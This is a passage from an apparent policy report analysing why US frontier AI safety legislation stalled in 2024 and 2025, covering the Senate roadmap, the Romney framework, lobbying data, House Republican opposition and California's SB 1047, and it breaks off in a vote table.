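The comparison is imperfect because the speech and the roadmap have different authors. Schumer called the 2023 framework "my vision", while the roadmap needed the agreement of two Republicans, Rounds and Young. The softer wording in 2024 could reflect what those two would sign, even if none of the four senators had changed their minds. But the four had been working together since before the speech, so the need to compromise was not new.

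Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) reported in June that the senators had "largely sidestepped" existential risk and had mentioned it only once. The word "existential" does appear only once, but the senators also referred to doomsday scenarios in the introduction and requested a study of AGI in the chapter on national security.

The roadmap is much weaker than the licensing requirement that Blumenthal and Hawley proposed in September 2023, but the working group had never endorsed that requirement. The roadmap mostly continues the four members' 2023 position, except that they had given up on passing one large law.

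### Reactions to the roadmap

Industry groups were pleased. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) reports that IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, praised the roadmap, and that the trade group Chamber of Progress welcomed the absence of "AI scaremongering" and of a single federal AI agency. IBM had been urging lawmakers to avoid licensing, so its approval suggests that companies opposed to licensing saw no threat in the plan. Richards (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, counted more than 80 recommendations and noted that many matched the Chamber's own, but the first example given was a shared computing resource for researchers, which is unrelated to safety duties.

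Most civil society groups were angry, but mainly about issues other than frontier safety. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law objected that the senators had done little about discrimination by AI systems already in use. Others complained about closed meetings and about paying industry for research. This criticism shows that the roadmap disappointed supporters of regulation, but it is not evidence of a change on frontier safety.

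The AI Now Institute's directors called the forums a "stalling tactic" that had diverted the momentum to regulate into a process dominated by industry. If they are right, the stall began in September 2023, when attention to AI was high and the election was more than a year away. The forums did take up the fall, and the report took five more months. This delay doesn't establish a motive, because a leader who wanted a law could have spent the time the same way as one who wanted to avoid it.

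Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, objected to several provisions in the roadmap aimed at "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks", citing the ideas for export controls and nuclear-style secrecy. His complaint suggests that the senators had not abandoned concern about severe harm.

People who worked on severe harm disagreed about the roadmap. The Center for AI Policy complained in *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024) that a year of listening had produced no draft legislation. Melissa Hopkins, a biosecurity adviser at Johns Hopkins University, approved of its focus on what particular AI systems can do and its attention to export controls, but wanted clearer liability for developers of models with dangerous biological abilities (reported in Frazier, *The Road to Regulating AI*, 2024). The Future of Life Institute's *Turning Vision into Action*,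 published on June 17, 2024, treated the roadmap as something to build on and proposed policies for putting it into law.

Frazier reported that Schumer told critics the working group had never meant the roadmap itself to produce legislation. It was meant to inform the committees, which could then draft bills to pass before the end of the year. Schumer's 2023 speech partly supports this account, since he had already given committees the leading role. But he also said then that senators would turn what they learned at the forums into legislation, and readers could reasonably have expected the working group to produce some of it. By Schumer's own standard, the roadmap should be judged by what the committees did next. Opposition was already forming elsewhere, including among House Republicans, but several safety proposals were still under consideration in the Senate.

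### The Romney framework

On April 16, 2024, a month before the roadmap came out, Senators Mitt Romney (R-UT), Jack Reed (D-RI), Jerry Moran (R-KS) and Angus King (I-ME) wrote to the working group to ask for much stronger measures. Their letter was published with a proposed framework (U.S. Senate, 2024). They wanted the developers of the most advanced models to guard against four "extreme risks": the development of biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. King's office described the framework as the first in Congress to deal only with extreme risks from AI (*King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks*, 2024).

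The senators' proposal would cover future models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order, if they were general-purpose or intended for work in one of the four dangerous fields. Companies selling or renting large amounts of computing power would report big customers and check who they were. A developer would notify a federal oversight body before starting to train a model, build in safeguards against the four risks, and protect the model from theft. Releasing the model would then require a license, which would depend only on whether the safeguards were sufficient. A low-risk model might be licensed for open release, while a riskier one might be limited to vetted customers. The senators left open whether the overseer would be the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency or a body shared among agencies.

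The Romney, Reed, Moran, King framework went well beyond the reporting duty in Biden's order. It was narrower than the Blumenthal-Hawley framework because it covered only future models and the four extreme risks. That left out the danger that an AI system might escape human control without anyone misusing it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about this danger, praised the senators in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) and asked them to add it.

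So two Republican senators were still proposing a license less than seven months before the election. That counts against the idea that Congress had already lost interest in strong measures by the spring. But four senators are a small group, and they described their letter as an attempt to start a dialogue.

The roadmap did not include their proposed license. The working group had received the letter only 29 days before publishing, after months of drafting, so the omission is weak evidence that the group considered and rejected the idea. In June, Romney told Roll Call that a law was unlikely that year because the Senate moves "as slow as molasses", especially in an election year. That explanation would apply whichever candidate was ahead.

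The sponsors did not introduce a bill until December, eight months after their April letter and after the election. By then Maggie Hassan (D-NH) had joined them, and they called it the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. According to Hassan's office, in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, it would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The new title emphasized competition more than the old one did, although the April letter had already said that American companies must keep their lead over foreign adversaries. *Senators intro bipartisan AI bill to mitigate existential risks*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called the bill a launchpad for the next Congress. The sitting Congress ended on January 3, 2025, which left little time to pass the bill, and it expired without being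 defeated in a vote.

### The Future of AI Innovation Act

A more modest bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, got further. Maria Cantwell (D-WA), who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, and Todd Young introduced it on April 18, 2024. It would have codified the AI Safety Institute, giving it a basis in law. Without one, a new administration could close or repurpose the institute without asking Congress. According to Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, the bill would also have had the institute develop standards and voluntary guidelines, and created facilities for evaluating models with the national laboratories. It included no licensing requirement and no duty to submit to tests.

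The committee had planned to consider the bill at a May markup, a meeting where members amend bills and vote on sending them forward. It pulled the bill from the agenda, as DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* noted, and did not take it up until July 31. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the bill that week. It passed by voice vote, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024), so there is no list of who voted for or against it. The sponsors included the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Roger Wicker as well as Young, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*.

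Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, led the opposition. He said the bill would codify "a radical AI Safety Institute", according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024) reported that he proposed replacing the bill with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's executive order and anything similar, and that no other senator supported him. But the committee accepted another Cruz amendment, which would bar federal agencies from promoting "equitable" design of AI systems, among other things. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor who had helped write the Biden administration's AI principles, said this amendment destroyed the bill. However, it mainly targeted policy on bias, and a committee spokesperson quoted by IT Brew (2024) said Cantwell accepted it to avoid delay, knowing there would be chances to fix the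 bill later.

Trump's odds of winning had reached their summer peak two weeks earlier, but the prospect of his victory did not stop this committee from approving a safety bill with Republican sponsors. The Center for AI Policy had been very critical in May, but its *Four Bills Advance to Ensure Commonsense AI Governance and Innovation* (2024) commended the committee. Schumer's defense of the roadmap looked better in August than it had in May.

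Even in July, broad support in committee did not guarantee that a bill would pass the Senate. On the day of the markup, opponents on the Senate floor blocked two bipartisan bills against deceptive AI in election advertising, as Schumer acknowledged the next day in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Commending Efforts*. Minor bills often pass the Senate by unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse. Without it, the majority leader has to use scarce floor time and usually find 60 votes.

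### The attempt to codify the institute after the election

Supporters hoped to attach the bill to the annual defense act. In October, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Anthropic and others wrote to Congress asking it to codify the institute's work by the end of 2024, according to NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*. Rounds added his name to the Senate bill after the election. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who sponsored the House version with Ted Lieu, was "very optimistic" that at least part of it would pass, but Bill Foster, a Democrat on the House's AI task force, said Republicans would not sign anything that looked like spending or regulation. Congress had given the institute $10 million in March, but neither version of the bill included dedicated funding.

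Despite earlier optimism, Schumer and House Speaker Mike Johnson did not get the package of AI measures they had been negotiating into the defense bill. Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024) reported that the package was missing when lawmakers published the bill in early December. On December 10 Schumer told the Senate that negotiators had been "feeling quite good" until the November elections, after which Senate Republicans "chose to walk away" (Congressional Record, 2024). This is the most direct evidence that the election stopped a frontier safety measure, and it comes from someone who took part in the talks.

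As a party leader, Schumer also had a reason to blame his opponents, and his charge was too broad. Rounds signed on to the bill after the vote, and Young was planning to reintroduce it. Later in the same speech, Schumer narrowed the charge to a "handful" of Republicans. Axios also attributed the failure to a few Republican holdouts, including Cruz, who considered the AI bills an extension of Biden's approach to regulation. Cruz had taken that position in July, so the election did not create the objection, but it probably made it more powerful. Cruz was about to become chair of the Commerce Committee, and the incoming president had promised to repeal Biden's order, so the holdouts could expect a better outcome by waiting.

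Democrats had also left the bill exposed to the election result. They controlled the Senate throughout 2024, and Schumer decided what came to the floor. The Lobby News' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* lists no action on the bill between the summer and December 18, when Cantwell formally reported it and it went onto the Senate's calendar, 140 days after the committee vote. Cruz might have blocked an earlier attempt as well, but by waiting for a year-end deal, the bill's supporters ensured that any deal would come after the election.

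Two common explanations for the retreat, company lobbying and overreach by safety advocates, don't fit the bill's failure well. The largest AI companies had asked Congress to pass the bill, and it contained only voluntary standards. Cruz objected to Biden's approach as a whole, which is closer to ordinary partisanship.

The roadmap's plans to promote innovation mostly stalled along with its plans for safety, which suggests that part of the problem was Congress's general difficulty in passing AI laws. On the day of the July markup, the committee approved the CREATE AI Act, which would have given researchers access to computing power, by 19 votes to 7, but it did not become law in that Congress either. The defense act that Congress passed on December 18 contained the first AI provisions of the two-year session, and probably the last, according to Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI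 Provisions* (2024). These provisions set up pilot programs to help the military adopt AI but did little to regulate the technology.

Young told Axios that no one had raised a substantive objection to the bill, and that he would be "happy to call it something else" if that helped. The bill lapsed when the Congress ended on January 3, 2025, seventeen days before Trump took office, and the AI Safety Institute still had no basis in law.

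## Lobbying and Republican opposition before the vote

A bill that passed the Senate in 2024 still had to pass the House, which Republicans controlled all year. In June, House Republicans ruled out new AI agencies and licensing requirements. Companies and trade groups had by then been hiring AI lobbyists in large numbers for more than a year, so the lobbyists may have persuaded the Republicans. Testing this requires knowing when the lobbying took place and what particular members of Congress thought before it grew.

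### When AI lobbying increased

Organizations that discuss specific laws or regulations with officials must file quarterly forms with Congress. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics, counts the organizations whose forms mention "AI" or "artificial intelligence." The count rose from 158 in 2022 to 451 in 2023, according to Henshall's *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?* (2024). OpenSecrets later put the 2023 figure at 458 and counted 648 organizations in 2024, according to TechCrunch's *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025). That is an increase of 41%, which TechCrunch misreported as 141%.

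Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants stricter AI rules, searches for more terms, including data centers, autonomous vehicles and facial recognition, so it finds more clients (the organizations that lobbyists work for). In the group's latest study, *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) also counted individual lobbyists and lobbyist-client pairs. A lobbyist who works for five companies counts as five pairs.

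| Measure | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizations (OpenSecrets) | 158 | 458 | 648 |
| Clients (Public Citizen) | 304 | 594 | 821 |
| Individual lobbyists (Public Citizen) | 1,332 | 2,210 | 3,101 |
| Lobbyist-client pairs (Public Citizen) | 1,672 | 3,555 | 4,792 |
| Share of all federal lobbyists (Public Citizen) | 11% | 17% | 24% |

Public Citizen's numbers were flat from 2020 to 2022. Every measure then had its largest percentage increase in 2023, though the number of individual lobbyists rose by almost 900 in both 2023 and 2024. *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, an Associated Press article carried by ABC News before the election, lists 460 organizations in 2023 and 462 in 2024. The second figure covers only part of 2024, so the small difference doesn't show that growth had nearly stopped. OpenSecrets had counted more than 550 organizations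 by the middle of that year, according to *AI Lobby Expands*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

The big increase in lobbying came before most of the setbacks in Congress. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley missed their end-of-2023 target for a detailed licensing proposal. Schumer gave up on a single comprehensive law in the spring of 2024, and the bill to codify the AI Safety Institute expired in January 2025. Lobbying therefore passes the simplest hoop test, though the gap was short. On January 4, 2024, ten months before the election, OpenSecrets, which followed Congress closely, reported in a headline that AI lobbying was growing "as legislative efforts stall" (listed in Tanglis and O'Grady's notes).

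These counts do not show that the lobbyists opposed safety rules, because the forms don't reveal which side an organization took, as *AI Lobby Expands* points out, or how much of its lobbying concerned AI. In Public Citizen's earlier study, *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, technology companies accounted for only about 20% of the lobbyist-client pairs in 2023. Intuit, which sells tax software, hired 64 lobbyists who worked on AI, four more than Microsoft. Hospitals, insurers and carmakers also lobbied on AI, and few of them had any stake in rules for frontier models. Some lobbyists wanted stronger rules, and the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement, had its own lobbying arm.

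Policy can also attract lobbyists. Public Citizen found that the number of lobbyists hired to press the White House on AI rose from 323 in the first quarter of 2023 to 931 in the fourth, and linked the increase to President Biden's executive order. Companies had reason to hire lobbyists once they knew an order was coming. The increase did not stop Biden from signing it.

### Spending by OpenAI and Anthropic

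OpenAI spent $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, the first year it did any, and $1.76 million in 2024, according to TechCrunch. Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. OpenAI had spent $800,000 by the middle of 2024, and its team of outside lobbyists had grown from three to 15, including former senator Norm Coleman.

These are large increases from a small base. Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025) reports that Meta's spending rose from $19.3 million to $24.2 million, an increase about twice what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent in 2024. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz went from $950,000 to $1.7 million, while Amazon's and Google's spending hardly changed. Meta's total also covers subjects such as children's online safety and privacy, so the amount it spent on AI lobbying is unknown.

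OpenAI and Anthropic spent most of this money too late to have caused the first setbacks. In 2023, when Blumenthal and Hawley missed their target, the two companies together spent $540,000. Some of their later lobbying also supported a safety measure, as both asked Congress to codify the institute's work. The increase in AI companies' spending is therefore poor evidence that they had turned against regulation.

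### The campaign led by IBM and Meta

In May 2024, Politico described a "loosely coordinated campaign" led by IBM and Meta, with support from the chipmaker Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, smaller AI companies and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. The campaign's message was that AI was more a business opportunity than an existential danger, and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. According to Politico, this had already led important lawmakers to tone down their warnings. Its main examples were the two leaders of the House's AI task force, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu.

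Obernolte told Politico in April 2024 that licensing frontier AI was "the wrong path" and that his colleagues had become more realistic and no longer imagined "an army of evil robots" taking over the world. Politico noted that he had spent months talking with IBM and its allies, but he had held both views for at least a year. In the spring of 2023, a week after the open letter that called for a pause in AI development, he told Fox News that requiring permits would only pass the problem to a bureaucracy that understood it no better than Congress did, and he asked what bad outcomes regulation was supposed to prevent. That May, *Digital data guardrails are the first step in regulating AI* (Obernolte, 2023) dismissed "evil robots with red laser eyes" as science fiction. The next day, a profile in *The Washington Post* reported that he had made the remark "many times".

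The campaign therefore did not change Obernolte's mind about licensing or robots. He might be right that it changed other lawmakers' minds, but he opposed licensing and welcomed the trend he described, and he did not name any lawmakers who had changed their minds.

Lieu is a better candidate for a real change. Politico contrasted his 2023 statement that he was "freaked out" by frontier models with his statement a year later that he would need to know "what is the threat or the harm" before legislating. The earlier phrase comes from his *New York Times* op-ed, *I'm a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out* (Lieu, 2023), which applied it to AI "left unchecked and unregulated". His own examples were self-driving cars, facial recognition, deepfakes and social media algorithms. A paragraph that ChatGPT wrote for him mentioned autonomous weapons and cyberattacks, but the article barely dealt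 with frontier safety.

Lieu wanted a dedicated agency to regulate AI, modeled on the Food and Drug Administration, but in the same article he predicted that Congress would not pass such a large change at once and proposed a commission to work out the details. By June 2023 he was stressing how little Congress knew, saying "We must also be humble" in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu, Buck, Eshoo and Sen Schatz Introduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill* (2023), which announced the commission bill. Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, introduced it with him. Both the Future of Life Institute and a leading technology trade group praised the bill, which suggests how little it committed anyone to. *Congressman Ted Lieu* (Selvin, 2023), a profile from that fall, reported that Lieu thought adopting existing non-binding standards would be a good first step for Congress, though he saw no reason to delay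 other regulation until the commission finished.

Lieu became more cautious about regulation. In January 2023 he argued that the country needed a regulator, and in 2024 he asked for proof of a specific harm. He had signed the extinction statement in between, which makes the later request more striking. But he was already stressing Congress's ignorance by mid-2023, and even in 2024 he allowed that "maybe we should be scared" of frontier models. His question in 2024 was close to one Obernolte had asked a year earlier, and by then the two men were co-chairing a task force. Lieu might have picked it up from Obernolte, from lobbyists, or from months of hearing evidence that he found thin, and Politico's account doesn't show which.

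Lobbyists and lawmakers told the Associated Press that the industry's efforts had worked, citing the lack of progress on bills to regulate AI. This is weak evidence, because most bills in Congress fail and lobbyists have clients to impress. The AP also reported that lobbyists spent much of their time explaining the technology to members and staff. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, said their usual advice was "don't do what the EU has done". Craig Albright, whose trade group represents Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM, said that on AI "we are pushing on an open door". He meant that Congress wanted to learn, but a Congress that was already receptive would also have needed less persuading.

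The Blumenthal-Hawley framework may be the best place to look for influence on a frontier safety measure. In June 2024, Axios reported that the two senators were likely to introduce a bill that included licensing within a couple of months. Blumenthal said they had been talking to IBM, which opposed licensing, about how regulation could work. The bill they introduced in September 2025 instead provided for federal evaluation of advanced AI. The talks alone show only that a critic of licensing had access to the senators, but comparing drafts from before and after the talks might show whether IBM changed the proposal.

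### The House Republican meeting

In June 2024, Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, met with Republican committee chairs and the Republican members of the AI task force. A person who was in the room told Axios that they opposed both Biden's executive order and the Senate roadmap. The same person listed what House Republicans would not support in a bill:

- new agencies or licensing requirements;
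- spending on research and development;
- provisions that would "unleash" trial lawyers on developers;
- favoring one technology over another, or placing burdens on new developers.

The first item ruled out the Blumenthal-Hawley and Romney frameworks, and the ban on helping trial lawyers would have ruled out most liability rules. The account of the closed meeting was anonymous, but Scalise and Obernolte publicly confirmed its main points. Scalise told Fox News that there was "no consensus" for AI legislation and that new regulations would "solve a problem that doesn't exist". He also asked why the country would want to "cede ground" to China. Obernolte said Scalise had made clear his position on licensing and new agencies.

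Neither Scalise nor Obernolte ruled out all legislation. Scalise was willing to look at gaps in existing law, and Obernolte had a short list of "easy, basic bills" that he hoped to pass that year. French Hill of Arkansas, another Republican on the task force, wanted to work through the economy sector by sector and called a European-style system premature. Lieu said he was surprised by how unfamiliar Scalise seemed with the task force's work. He thought its members from both parties agreed on encouraging innovation while reducing harm.

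Axios presented the meeting as a clash with the bipartisan approach in the Senate. Senator Todd Young, who had helped write the roadmap, disputed this. "We're actually in agreement", he said, "no new bureaucratic agency, no heavy-handed licensing regime." He added that everything that could pass the Senate that year was consistent with those views. Young had an interest in playing down the disagreement, because he needed House votes for his own bills. He also overstated the agreement, since Scalise objected to the billions in spending that the roadmap requested. However, his claim about licensing fits the roadmap, which did not propose a licensing regime.

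Hawley was the clearest Republican dissenter. He still supported licensing and warned Congress against repeating "all the same mistakes" it had made with social media. His position had not changed since September 2023, and as far as the record shows, Obernolte's had not either. The change came in June, when the House's second-ranking Republican took a side.

Industry lobbying explains only part of what the House Republicans said. Companies opposed to licensing got what they wanted, and the warning about China matches the message Politico attributed to IBM and Meta. But IBM's chief executive and the US Chamber of Commerce had welcomed the roadmap, which House Republicans rejected. Microsoft supported the CREATE AI Act, and big companies generally stood to gain from federal spending on research. If Republicans had simply been doing what companies asked, they would have had no reason to oppose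 that spending. Their list looks more like the party's usual objections to agencies, spending and lawsuits, applied to AI.

### Trump's pledge, the platform and the investors

Trump promised in December 2023 to cancel Biden's executive order, little more than a month after Biden signed it. The Republican platform repeated the promise in July 2024. As quoted in the New York Review of Books, the platform calls the order "dangerous", says it hinders innovation and imposes "Radical Leftwing ideas", and promises AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". It does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks, or any of the order's frontier safety measures, such as the duty to report safety tests.

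Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run Andreessen Horowitz, endorsed Trump in the same month that the platform came out. Their firm had AI funds worth billions of dollars, and by their own account they were the world's biggest investors in cryptocurrency, which the platform also promised to protect. They objected to the kind of rule that frontier safety advocates wanted. Andreessen said that the government should regulate applications of AI and leave the underlying technology alone, because otherwise "you're regulating math". That objection would apply to a reporting requirement based on the computing power used to train a model, since such a requirement regulates the technology and not its applications.

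Trump's first pledge came about seven months before these endorsements, so the endorsements did not produce it. Horowitz said Trump wrote the platform's words on AI himself, which would mean Trump was restating an existing position. But Horowitz is not a neutral witness, and the claim suits a donor accused of buying a policy. Investors could also have influenced Trump or his advisers privately before they endorsed him. In 2023, Andreessen published his case against slowing technology, and his firm was already lobbying in Washington. The dates rule out only the simplest explanation, that Trump adopted the policy in return for the endorsements.

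The tech right may have influenced how important the issue was to the campaign. Trump told the two investors that AI was "very scary" but that the United States had to win, or China would. The Review also cites reports that his advisers had drafted an order requiring an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations". His advisers were therefore planning how to carry out a promise made at a rally several months before the vote.

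### Whether the opposition depended on the election

The election campaign probably affected Republicans in 2024. Axios observed in June that both parties had less reason to cooperate as the vote approached, because each wanted to blame the other for the lack of progress. Opposing Biden's order also meant agreeing with Trump, who had been attacking it for six months. Jacob Helberg, a Trump supporter who advised the data company Palantir, was among those explaining the House Republicans' position to reporters.

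Little suggests that House Republicans came to oppose licensing because they expected Trump to win. Obernolte had opposed permits since the spring of 2023. In mid-June 2024, forecasters disagreed about which candidate was ahead. Neither Scalise nor Obernolte gave a reason that depended on the result. If Trump had lost, they would still have objected to new agencies, European-style regulation and falling behind China. They might have objected more strongly, since a new agency would then have answered to a Democratic president.

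Republican opponents' power to block legislation depended on who controlled Congress. If Democrats had won the House, Scalise would no longer have controlled its agenda, but a licensing bill would still usually have needed 60 votes in the Senate. In 2024 the Democratic caucus had 51 seats, and only three Republican senators, Hawley, Romney and Moran, had put their names to a licensing proposal. Together they would have made 54 votes, and there is no sign that every Democrat supported licensing. Young, one of the Republicans most interested in AI legislation, opposed it. Licensing therefore faced much the same obstacle in the Senate whoever won the presidency.

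The executive order's survival depended on the election far more directly than licensing did, because a president could cancel the order without Congress. Republican resistance in Congress mostly predated the campaign and blocked new measures, whereas Trump's pledge to cancel the order threatened an existing measure, and he could carry it out only if he won.

### The 2025 vote on state AI laws

Republicans were still divided over AI regulation in mid-2025, when any unity created by Trump's victory would have been easiest to see. In May the House approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of Trump's large budget bill. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025). Seventeen Republican governors and a group of 40 state attorneys general had opposed it, while the US Chamber of Commerce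 supported it.

Neither vote measures Republican opinion well. The House voted on the moratorium as part of a bill that also covered taxes, spending and much else. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she had not known the moratorium was in the bill and would have voted no if she had. The Senate vote overstates how united the opposition was. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes hours of bargaining in which Ted Cruz offered to shorten the ban to five years and add exemptions. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee accepted the compromise, then abandoned it after Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and others complained. By about one in the morning, according to a lobbyist on the winning side, "everyone sort of realised that the votes weren't there". Senators who had supported the moratorium then had nothing to gain from voting to keep it.

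The vote is consistent with most Republican senators having been willing to accept the moratorium. Republicans held 53 seats and could pass the budget bill without Democrats, so four defections were enough to defeat the moratorium. Woolf names Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson as rebels, and Blackburn was the fourth.

Opinion seems to have moved toward Cruz. In July 2024, no other senator on the Commerce Committee supported his proposal to suspend Biden's order for ten years. A year later, a ten-year ban on state AI laws had passed the House and come within a few votes of passing the Senate. The two proposals had different targets, and it helped the second that it was part of a bill Trump badly wanted. Still, it is hard to imagine the House passing such a ban if a Democratic president had to sign it.

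Most Republicans who resisted the moratorium had not become supporters of frontier safety. In their letter, the governors endorsed Trump's goal of "American AI dominance" but objected to taking power from the states. Blackburn worried about children, musicians and conservatives. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator who campaigned against the moratorium, wanted Texas to keep its "light touch" approach while protecting children. A dislike of federal power could lead someone to oppose both a federal licensing agency in 2024 and a federal ban on state laws in 2025. Woolf quoted some conservatives who feared machines that might surpass humans, but their objections were often religious, and few had taken part in the policy debates of 2023.

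A November 2023 Ipsos survey cited by the New York Review of Books found that more than 70% of Americans, in both parties, favored standards to test AI and ensure its safety. Scalise's position was therefore far from what many Republicans told pollsters, although a general question about standards is weak evidence of their views on licensing.

Industry's influence on Republican leaders is easier to document after the election than before it. In August 2025, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and others pledged $200 million to new political groups that would oppose candidates skeptical of AI, as Woolf reported. According to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026), the firm had become the first outsider that senior White House officials and Republican congressional aides called when considering moves that might affect companies' AI plans. No comparable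 evidence links the firm to the House Republicans' position in June 2024, which Obernolte was already defending before most of the lobbyists arrived.

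## California's SB 1047, from introduction to veto

Congress passed no frontier safety bill in 2024, but California's legislature did. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on February 7. The state Senate approved it on May 21, six days after the US Senate's roadmap came out, and both houses approved an amended version by large majorities in late August. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on September 29, about five weeks before the presidential election. The veto is some evidence that the retreat began before Trump's victory, although the legislature's strong support for the bill complicates that account.

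The veto of SB 1047 stalled AI safety policy but did not reverse it. Brice (2024), in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, wrote that the bill would have set a de facto national standard because no federal law existed.

### What the bill required

In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if that computing power cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data), if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. President Biden's executive order used the same 10²⁶ figure. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year, but the $100 million minimum would have changed only with inflation.

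That spring, Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, wrote that no model of this size publicly existed yet. Its statement appears in a committee analysis reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047*. So the bill, like the framework from Senator Romney's group, was written for the next generation of models.

Wiener wanted to prevent what the bill called "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. This last category covered part of the danger of AI escaping human control, a danger the Romney framework had left out. The bill excluded harm from information that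 an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse and be able to shut it down completely. The developer would also have had to write and follow a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy, and explain in the protocol how it would test for critical harms and under what conditions it would order a shutdown. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

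After releasing a model, developers would still have had to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2026, and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. Companies renting out very large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and, if the legislature funded it, provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

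The strongest provision prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Wiener's bill went further than Biden's order, which only required companies to report, but it let developers judge the risk themselves and release a model without a license or other permission. The attorney general could then sue if the developer had failed to take reasonable care. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation, in addition to any damages.

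### What the August amendments removed

On August 15, Wiener weakened the bill by agreeing to a long list of changes. Bustamante, writing for the European Audiovisual Observatory, describes them as substantial and as a response to industry advice. Nathan Calvin goes through them one by one in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He was a lawyer for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, another co-sponsor, and had reason to present the concessions as sensible clarifications, but the official summaries of the bill's successive versions confirm the main changes.

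Wiener removed the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would have supervised developers. Its most important work went to the existing Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the agency's rules. Companies no longer had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, or charge all customers for models and computing power from a uniform price list. The duty to give "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe became a duty to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law. Wiener also made the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning permanent, to reassure people who build on open models, which anyone can download and modify.

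The change to the penalties probably weakened the bill most. Under the earlier text, the state could have fined a company for breaking the rules even if no harm resulted. The August amendments allowed these fines only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat. The attorney general could still have asked a court to order a company to comply, but as Calvin explains, California courts grant such orders only where irreparable injury is likely. A company that skimped on testing would therefore have faced little risk of punishment until something went wrong.

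A few amendments made the bill stricter. Companies would have had to publish redacted versions of their protocols and audit reports, which the earlier version had them send to the state. The amendments also moved the first audits up from 2028 to 2026 and required auditors to follow binding rules.

The concessions won over few of the organized opponents. Anthropic gave the amended bill qualified support, but OpenAI opposed it. In a letter hosted by the technology trade group NetChoice (2024), a coalition acknowledged that the bill's supporters had amended it "in good faith" but still asked for a veto because the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". No amendment could have met that objection without changing the bill's basic approach.

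### The votes

News reports and press releases from Senator Scott Wiener's office differ on the vote counts. Ghaffary (2024) gives the Assembly vote as 41 to 9, while the office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* gives it as 49 to 15. The office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* gives the final Senate vote as 29 to 9. Members sometimes add or change votes after a roll call, which may explain the differences. The counts below come from the legislature's history of the bill, as reproduced in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

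| Date in 2024 | Vote | Ayes | Noes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2 | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9 | 0 |
| April 23 | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11 | 0 |
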